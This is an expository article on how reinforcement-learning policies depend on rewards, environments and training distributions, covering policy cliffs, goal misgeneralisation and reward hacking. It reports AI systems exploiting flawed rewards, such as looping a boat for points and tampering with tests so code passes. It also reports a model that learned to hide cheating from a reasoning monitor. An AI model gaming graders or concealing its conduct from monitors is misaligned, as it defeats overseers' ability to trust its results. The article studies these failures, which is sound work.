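# Sensitivity of reinforcement-learning policies to environment details and training distribution

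## How reward and environment together determine a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The system acts, a reward signal scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

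Designers choose a reward with some purpose in mind, the intended goal. What the policy does depends on both the reward and the environment, meaning everything the policy interacts with in training. The same reward can produce quite different policies in different environments, and the difference does not always show in the training score.

### States, actions and rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement-learning terms using a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The dynamics are how one state leads to the next, which here means how fast the room warms and cools. The reward is 1 for each step on which the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat might learn a policy of turning the heater on whenever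 the temperature is below 70°F. Lambert adds that this may not be the best policy, depending on the exact dynamics.

Suppose the room gains one degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off. The rule then keeps the room between 69 and 70 and earns reward on every step. So does a second rule that turns the heater on only when the room has cooled to 68. With a stronger heater that adds five degrees per step, the room jumps from 69 to 74 under the first rule and spends two steps in every six above the permitted band. Under the second rule it jumps from 68 to 73 and spends only one step in six above the band. The reward function is unchanged, but the first rule now earns reward on four steps in six and the second on five.

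Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards over an episode (one run from a starting state to an end). Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a policy gains slightly by being quick. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step, so it partly describes the environment.

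### The training objective

Most training environments contain many situations. A maze game, for instance, may generate a new layout for every episode. Each instance is called a level, and the training distribution is how often each level occurs in training. In Procgen, a widely used suite of video games, a single number determines each level. The standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the game's full range of levels. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat the level as determining where the episode starts, how the world responds, what the policy observes and what earns reward, which is the whole decision problem except the set of available actions.

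The training objective is the average return over levels drawn from the training distribution. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with $\pi$ for the policy, $\theta$ for a level, $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ for the training distribution and $R$ for the reward function, it reads

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda^{\text{Train}}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\,\gamma^t\Big]\Big].$$

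The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average is over levels, and the inner average is over everything that can happen within a level, given its starting states, its dynamics and the policy's actions.

The reward function appears once in this expression, and the environment enters three times. The training distribution $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ fixes which levels occur and how much each one counts. If returns lie between 0 and 1, levels that make up one per cent of this distribution can move the average by at most 0.01, however badly the policy behaves in them. The environment also enters through the dynamics, since the next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on how the level responds to the action.

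A policy can only act on what it observes. This third entry is easy to miss because the formula does not show it. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which may call for a different action. A policy that receives only the current view has to treat all those places alike, but one that also receives earlier views may be able to tell them apart. The best available policy therefore changes even though the maze and the reward do not.

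Kirk and colleagues apply the same scheme to self-driving cars. A new city changes the starting situations, a different road surface changes the dynamics, weather and daylight change the observations, and the destination changes the reward. A developer may be able to train only in certain cities or certain weather, while the car will be driven in others. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of situation occurs once the system is in use. Replacing $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ with this distribution gives the average return that users will get, but training does not use that average.

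### How training changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods, the family behind most current language-model training, work by a simple loop. The policy acts in a batch of levels and the algorithm scores each episode. It then adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that actions which led to better results than expected become likelier, and actions which led to worse results become rarer. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters and $A_t$, the advantage, for how much better an action turned out than the average in that state, the direction of the adjustment is

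$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the average return. Lambert's derivation of this formula begins with the probability of a whole episode, which multiplies the policy's choices by the environment's transitions. The transition terms then drop out, because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. The algorithm therefore needs no description of the environment at all. Everything it picks up about the environment comes from the episodes it happens to sample.

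The policy itself produces the episodes it is trained on. In supervised learning, the model fits a data set prepared in advance, whereas reinforcement-learning agents collect their own data by exploring. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this difference as central to how well policies generalize to new levels. States that the policy never reaches contribute nothing to its training, and every update changes which states it will reach next. The designer therefore controls the levels, but only indirectly controls the experience within them. A thermostat that settled early on switching at 70 degrees in the gentle room would rarely encounter 68 again, so it would collect almost no data about what happens there.

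### What an environment is for a language model

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats a language model's state as the history of the interaction so far and an action as a stretch of text, such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe the rest of the setup. A prompt sets the task. Tools determine what the model can do, such as running code, searching documents or clicking buttons. A sandbox, often a software container, holds the files and programs the tools act on. A grader then scores the attempt, for example by running tests or having another language model mark the work against a rubric.

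One of their examples is a code repository frozen while some of its tests fail. The prompt is a request for a fix, the sandbox provides an operating system and a way to edit files, and the grader reruns the tests. Another is a copy of the Airbnb website, on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. Each such task is a level in the sense used above. The software determines the dynamics. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a training library in which the model and the environment take turns until a stopping condition holds. The library parses each tool call, executes it and appends the result to the conversation. A tool that cut off long error messages would therefore change what the model can observe, even if the task and the grader stayed the same.

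Some environments generate their own problems. *RLVE* (2025) defines an environment as an input template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a program that checks answers. In a sorting environment, the generator produces longer arrays at higher difficulty. In a Sudoku environment, the checker tests whether the grid obeys the rules, since a puzzle may have several solutions. Comparing the grid with a single stored solution would penalise other correct answers and so affect the learned policy.

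Earlier training from human feedback used a much simpler environment. As Lambert describes it, the model received a prompt from a data set and wrote one response, which a learned model of human preferences scored as a whole. Nothing the model wrote affected the next prompt, so the environment had almost no dynamics. Training with tools and multi-step tasks has reintroduced them.

Whether a task is useful for training also depends on the model attempting it. A common method scores several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average of the others. With four attempts and one success, the success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. If all four fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Their biggest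 worry, however, was reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy shaped by the reward and the environment together. The policy was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

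The boat's behavior is usually attributed to a bad reward. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward for steps toward the final outcome, and observes that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". Points for targets are not potential-based. A potential-based reward equals the change in some quantity attached to each state, such as distance along the track, so a boat that returns to its starting point has earned nothing overall, apart from the effect of discounting.

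This is correct, but the scoring rule is only part of the cause. OpenAI also cites the layout, which allowed a high score without finishing the course. One loop could hit three targets, which reappeared in time for the next pass, so circling for a whole episode earned more points than driving the course. If the game's designers had placed those targets along the route and made each one disappear permanently once hit, the same rule of points per target would have favoured driving the course, and discounting would have added some incentive to do it quickly. OpenAI did not run that variant, so this is a deduction from the scoring. Researchers who trained on such a course would have seen the boat race and would have had little reason to doubt their reward.

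### Two kinds of change and two kinds of failure

Moving the targets could mean two different experiments. One can move them after training and watch how the finished lagoon-circling policy behaves on the new course, or move them before training and train a new policy on that course. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did both with a simulated mouse in a maze. They trained a policy with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places without further training. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They also trained new policies with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the resulting policy did when the cheese could be anywhere.

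How a trained policy behaves in a new environment is a separate question from what policy would result from training there. If the thermostat that switches at 70 is moved into the room with the strong heater, it will keep overshooting on two steps in six. That result does not show how a thermostat trained in that room would behave, since the reward there favours waiting until 68.

A policy can also fail in different ways after a change. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid maze in which the start and the goal were always in the same squares during training. One policy might have memorised the route, so it gets stuck when the start moves. This is a capability failure, meaning that the policy behaves incompetently in the new situation. Another policy might be able to find its way from anywhere, but still go to the goal's old square after the goal has moved. This is goal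 misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues also found it in the video game CoinRun. They consider it potentially the more dangerous failure, because a policy that keeps its skills can use them to reach very bad outcomes, whereas incompetence leads only to accidents.

To make the distinction exact, they compared how probable a path is if the system is pursuing some goal with how probable it is under a mixture of unoptimised policies. The calculated probability that the behaviour was goal-directed was 0.9999 for the path to the old goal square and 0.07 for the path that got stuck. The method needs a prior over possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in their video-game experiments they instead proposed a plausible goal based on the observed behaviour.

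The boat in the lagoon fits neither category, because it was competent and scored very well on the reward it was trained on. A policy that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly on its training reward once the situation changes, so evaluating it with that reward in the new situation would reveal the failure. The same test would not reveal the boat's failure, because the boat would score well.

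## Why a small change can switch the best policy

Both thermostat rules earned full reward in the room with the gentle heater, but one did better than the other with a stronger heater. Switches like this are common because training searches for the best policy, and which policy is best can change even when no policy's reward changes much.

Suppose an agent in a maze stands at a fork. Route A takes 4 steps to a reward of 1, and route B takes 5 steps to a reward of 1.10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth $0.9^4 \times 1 = 0.656$ and B is worth $0.9^5 \times 1.10 = 0.650$, so the best policy always takes A. If the designer raises B's reward to 1.11, B is worth 0.655 and A is still better. At 1.12, B is worth 0.661 and the best policy always takes B. That last increase of 0.01 changes the whole route but raises the best attainable return by less than 1 per cent.

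A change of layout can also switch the best policy. With B's reward back at 1.10, one extra tile on route A cuts A's value to 0.590 and makes B the better route. If the tile is there before training, the best policy takes B and earns 1 per cent less than the best policy in the old maze. If someone adds the tile after training, a trained policy that always takes A will keep taking it and earn 10 per cent less.

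### Smooth values and abrupt choices

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives the general argument. It rests on the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the best return available to an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

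An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows.

Suppose the designer changes the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ in any situation, and let $D$ be the largest change that this causes in any action value. The immediate reward contributes at most $\varepsilon$ to that change. The value of what follows contributes at most $\gamma D$, because later values also move by at most $D$ and count for less. So $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, which rearranges to

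$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, action values change by at most ten times the change in reward, and they change by that much only if the reward changes on every step. In the maze, only one reward changed, and it arrived late, so raising it by 0.01 changed B's value by 0.006.

The bound also limits which actions can become best. The leading action's value can fall by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount, so the leading action stays best if its lead is more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward wherever every state has a single best action and keeps one under nearby rewards. When the agent picks from a finite list, such as the word fragments (tokens) that a language model can write next, this means that a small enough change in reward leaves the best action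 in a state unchanged.

When two actions tie, however, both belong to the set of best actions, and the slightest advantage for one removes the other. Xu proves that this can always happen by adding a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ to one of the tied action values, then solving the Bellman equation backwards for a reward function that produces exactly these new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. The favoured action is now the only best one, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so a policy that used to take the other action must switch to stay optimal. Dividing the choice evenly between tied actions does not avoid the problem, because with two of them the probabilities go from one half each to one and zero.

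*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomise. Return is a linear function over this solid, so some corner always has the maximum return. As the reward gradually changes, one corner stays best until it ties with another, and any further change moves the optimum to that other corner. The two corners, which in the maze are the two routes, need not be close together.

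### What a softer choice buys and costs

One remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the training objective. A number called the temperature, $\alpha$, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then spreads its choices according to a softmax formula. At the fork, with no other decisions along either route, the formula is

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(Q_A - Q_B)/\alpha}}.$$

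| Temperature | Probability of B at reward 1.11 | Probability of B at reward 1.12 | Return lost if B's reward is only 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy bonus | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.99 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.47 | 0.74 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.014 |

At a temperature of 0.05, raising B's reward from 1.11 to 1.12 moves the probability of taking B by three percentage points, whereas previously it switched the route outright. The agent now takes the worse route almost half the time, but this hardly matters near the tie because the routes are worth nearly the same. If B's reward were only 1.00, the agent would still take B 21 per cent of the time and lose about 2 per cent of its return. Lower temperatures avoid that loss but bring back part of the jump, and a temperature of 0.001 brings back most of it.

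Xu proves that with any positive temperature $\alpha$, the policy changes smoothly with the reward. If the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the action probabilities in a state shift by at most $\varepsilon / (2\alpha(1-\gamma))$ in total variation distance, which at the fork is the change in the probability of B. This bound can be too loose to be useful. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is 100, so the bound for a reward change of 0.01 is 1, the largest shift possible, while the actual shift was 0.03.

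Language-model training often uses a related penalty for departing from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty is also a softmax, weighted by the starting model's probabilities, so in principle it too changes smoothly.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small language models on text versions of simple grid games and found that entropy bonuses did little to prevent exploits. In one game, a boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile to collect its reward, without completing laps. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 left such exploits in place, and 0.1 made the models' output incoherent. This is consistent with Xu's theorem, which describes how the optimum responds to a change in reward and assumes that training finds the optimum. The models never tried completing laps, so training had no such attempts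 to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that a bonus on individual tokens produces small variations in wording, whereas to discover the lap a model must commit to a different course over many moves.

### Changes in the dynamics

The same reasoning applies when the environment responds differently to the agent's actions. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the old and new transition probabilities, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. If values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the new probabilities alter the average value of the next state by at most $\delta V_{\max}$. The largest change in action value then satisfies $D \le \gamma(\delta V_{\max} + D)$, which gives a standard bound:

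$$D \le \frac{\gamma\, \delta\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the fork example with B's reward at 1.11, route A is worth 0.656 and route B is worth 0.655, so A is the best route. If A becomes slightly slippery, so that one step in a hundred fails and leaves the agent where it was, A's value falls to 0.653 and B becomes the best route. This drop of 0.003 is much smaller than the change of about 0.10 that the bound permits.

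Errors of this kind matter more in long tasks. If the agent can receive a reward on every step, $V_{\max}$ grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step, and the simulator omits a 1 per cent chance on each step of falling into a pit and receiving nothing more. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the pit reduces the return by 8 per cent. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where the return depends on many more steps, it reduces the return by half. Another policy that avoids the pit could therefore be much worse in the simulator and still be the best in reality.

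### Sudden shifts as agents become more capable

Behaviour can also switch while the reward and environment stay fixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, designed nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended reward.

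In one traffic simulation, a network controlled cars joining a motorway. It was meant to shorten the average commute, but its training reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the motorway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to make room.

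The intended reward fell under five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly as networks grew. Longer training also lowered the intended reward in Riverraid, and finer control over acceleration lowered it in the traffic environment. The flawed and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, so a weak connection between them does not explain the failures. The correlation reflects behaviour that a policy already shows, and a more capable agent may find behaviour outside that range.

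These shifts have a different cause from Xu's cliffs. Blocking the ramp presumably always beat merging under the speed reward, but small networks did not find it or could not carry it out. In Xu's argument, the scores of a fixed set of policies change, whereas in the traffic case the scores stayed the same and training gained access to another policy. Either way, the switch comes from choosing the highest-scoring available policy, and smooth progress on the training reward beforehand gives little warning of it.

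Later evidence from language models is mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. By the end of training, 8 per cent of solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. With the same reward and training budget, the figure was 48 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 65 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Beigi and colleagues call the pattern threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise.

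Çağatan and Zhao found no threshold over the same range of sizes. The exploit in their boat-race task appeared at 1.5 billion parameters and persisted at 14 billion. It required only a step forward and a step back, so even the smallest model could find it. A capability threshold therefore probably depends on how hard the exploit is to discover, and a designer who does not know the exploit cannot locate the threshold.

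### From exact optima to trained networks

Xu's theorems describe perfect optimisers, but trained networks are imperfect. For *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, some of them by adding random noise to the transition probabilities. In several cases, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in it. This would be impossible if training always found the best policy for the training environment.

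Near a tie, the learning signal is also weak. When B leads by 0.005 and the agent takes each route half the time, choosing B has an advantage of less than 0.003 over the average. Random variation in returns can easily hide a difference that small. A real network would therefore not switch routes exactly at 1.111, the reward where the optimum changes, and it might keep whichever route it learned first.

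If training reliably gets within 1 per cent of the best possible return, it can produce either route when the reward for B is between 1.10 and about 1.12. The switching point becomes a band of rewards in which the return does not determine the behaviour, so behaviour is no easier to predict. The band is wider if training is less exact. A weaker claim from Xu's analysis still holds without exact optimisation, namely that policies with almost equal returns can behave very differently.

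Exact ties are still common in language-model training because many tasks are graded pass or fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of grading as one reason different behaviours get the same reward. A short proof, a rambling one, and reasoning unrelated to the answer all score 1 if the final answer is right. Xu points out that this equality carries through the Bellman equation, so many possible next tokens share the maximum value.

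When two policies earn the same reward, the reward does not favour the one that keeps behaviour users care about. Xu cites measurements by Fu and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, which rewarded only correctness. Correct answers rose from 14 to 28 per cent, while answers that obeyed every constraint in the prompt, such as a required format or length, fell from 16 to 10 per cent.

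A small extra reward can then have a large effect, and some training algorithms amplify it. GRPO, the algorithm that Çağatan and Zhao used, divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores among attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts all pass and two of them receive a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. After the division, the gap in advantage between the tidy and untidy attempts is as large as it would be between two passes and two failures. The bonus is negligible when some attempts fail, but it determines the direction of training once all of them pass.

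*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) directly tested an added reward by giving a bonus of half a standard deviation to any response that contained the word "absolutely" and leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. Models that reasoned before answering started using the word sooner than those that didn't, but both kinds ended up using it almost as often as possible. Half a standard deviation is not a tiny change, so this is not evidence of a cliff in Xu's strict sense. It does show that a modest bonus can lead to near-total adoption of a behaviour that barely lowers the rest of the reward.

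Designers can deliberately use a small change in reward to switch the best policy. Xu describes work by Aggarwal and Welleck, who subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer missed a requested length. Their models learned to keep to the length without losing accuracy.

Many failures of trained models don't require two policies to be tied for best. If honest attempts at a programming task pass 40 per cent of the time and tampering with the tests always passes, tampering is the better policy under that grader. Xu also discusses a case in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. Xu reads this as a jump between policies but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. If the reward change was large, a large change in behaviour would not be surprising.

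Xu's own experiments provide at most suggestive evidence. Xu compared three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Each was trained on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind of prompt. The second version used a "slight modification" of the first version's safety reward model. The third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Both changes led to large differences on safety and values tests outside the training data.

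Xu does not say how large the slight modification was, and reports no repeated runs or error bars. Training included a weak penalty for departing from the starting model, so the objective had no true discontinuity, though such a weak penalty still allows very steep changes. A more serious problem is that the three models might have differed by chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, and even runs with identical settings differed in when cheating reached half of all attempts. Xu trained only one model per condition, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the altered reward from this kind of variation.

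## Goals that the training distribution cannot tell apart

If two goals call for the same actions in every training level, a policy earns the same reward whichever one it pursues, even when the reward function is exactly what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

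The trained policy reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, without further training, the policy generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Training had used 100,000 levels, so a shortage of levels was not the cause. The terrain and enemies varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Going right is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere.

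### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by classifying levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is a distinguishing level if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short under the intended goal by more than a chosen amount $C$:

$$\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta) > C.$$

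The left-hand side is the policy's regret, the return it loses in level $\theta$ compared with the best possible policy there.

Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to find cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to go to the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can usually go to the corner, stay there until time runs out and earn no reward. A maze with the cheese walled off elsewhere is also non-distinguishing, even though it looks different from the usual training levels, because every policy earns zero reward in it.

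The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution is $\alpha$, and their share in deployment is $\beta$. Trouble is most likely when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level, and its return in deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best.

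The proof is short. On non-distinguishing levels the proxy policy earns as much as the best policy, by definition. On distinguishing levels it might earn 0 where the best policy earns 1, but those levels carry only a weight of $\alpha$ in the average. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels. So

$$\text{loss in training} \le \alpha \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{loss in deployment} > \beta C.$$

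Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$, so that 999 in every 1,000 training mazes have the cheese in the corner. If a perfect policy earns a reward of 1 in every maze, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.999, which is within 0.1 per cent of the best possible score. Few developers would notice a gap that small, or keep training to close it. The same mouse may earn nothing in deployment if every maze there has the cheese somewhere else.

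The proof assumes the worst case, in which the proxy policy loses the whole return on a distinguishing level. If it loses only $L$ there, its training loss is $\alpha L$, and it counts as trained whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon / L$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a proxy policy that loses the whole return counts as trained if distinguishing levels make up at most 1 per cent of training, while the limit is 10 per cent for one that loses a tenth of the return. Proxy policies that lose less on each distinguishing level are therefore harder to train away.

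More exact optimisation makes $\varepsilon$ smaller, but it cannot help when $\alpha$ is zero. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study that case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous if two goals have the same set of optimal policies under all the training distributions. They prove that if training might produce any agent that is fully capable in such an environment, it might produce one that optimises the wrong goal elsewhere.

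One of their examples is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. Predicting whether the code is correct therefore earns the same reward in training as predicting what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Adding distinguishing levels is hard here because someone would have to find those faults to reward the right answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels.

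Both results concern what training could produce, and neither gives a probability. A real training algorithm is more likely to produce some of the policies that fit its data than others, so experiments are needed to measure how often training produces a policy that pursues the proxy.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of new CoinRun policies, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the policy missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. They tried no share between zero and 2 per cent, so the experiment does not show at what share the failure sets in.

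*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the failure with a different training algorithm and tested a different remedy, which varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of every training level. Over ten random seeds, the resulting policies collected coins placed anywhere. The training levels therefore need not closely resemble the deployment levels, as long as running to the end sometimes misses the coin.

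The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues widened the cheese's region around the upper right corner from size 1 to size 16, the policies kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since by then the corner was often the wrong place. Widening the region may have penalised going straight to the corner but barely penalised heading for the upper right and then looking for cheese. A mouse that used the second strategy would do well with a small region and badly with cheese at the lower left. Whether a level distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy always depends on the proxy, and a designer may have considered only one.

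Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold more systematically. They built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid, where each square had a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. They trained policies at values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, using domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed, deliberately varied distribution. They then tested each policy on levels from a generator that mostly makes distinguishing levels.

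| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | About 10% |

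Below these shares, the policies still earned high returns on the usual levels. On levels that distinguish the two goals, they scored poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy goal, so simple incompetence cannot explain the poor scores.

A threshold of 10 per cent is high. At a share of 5 per cent, a mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner loses up to 5 per cent of the attainable return, and ordinary training evidently did not correct a loss of roughly that size. This is consistent with Theorem 1 if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$ before training, so the theorem could not have been used to predict the threshold or the tenfold difference between the two cheese games. The threshold was lower in the dish game even though the researchers had favoured the proxy there by encoding the dish's position six times in the observation. One plausible reason is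 that the cheese and dish move together from level to level, so the mouse has to learn to navigate to a changing position anyway, which it never has to do when the cheese is always in the corner. Substantially longer training in the dish game made the policies only slightly more robust.

These thresholds also apply only to ordinary training. Regret-based methods, which select levels where the policy does badly, can work with fewer levels that distinguish the goals in the original distribution.

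### When the proxy is only roughly right

In CoinRun, going right matched the intended goal perfectly during training. In the keys-and-chests environment, the proxy is collecting keys, which is a useful step towards the goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a policy for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key.

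The researchers then tested the policy in levels with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key-collecting was easier to learn because keys come up more often than rewards.

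This habit mostly delays the agent. With their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of the next chest by only about 5 per cent. The loss becomes serious when detours add up or the episode ends with chests unopened. By the reasoning above, a proxy that loses so little reward per detour can persist through training even if it is slightly wrong in a fair number of levels.

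Episode length can also hide the difference between two goals. Shah and colleagues built a 14-by-14 gridworld with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy focuses on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

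The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "always prefer shields" does about as well there as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In the longer test, agents trained on 25 steps often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on 200.

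The short episodes partly distinguished the two goals, because the 25-step agents earned reward for eating apples and never for collecting shields. In the test, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, but they did not pursue shields exclusively. Learned goals can evidently lie anywhere between the intended goal and the proxy.

In this game the agent creates the unfamiliar situation itself, by killing the monsters. Shah and colleagues give a starker example, a gridworld where the agent earns a point for each tree it chops and learns continuously, with no resets. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree on each step is about 29 per cent when nine of a maximum of ten trees are standing, about 9 per cent with one and one in a million with none.

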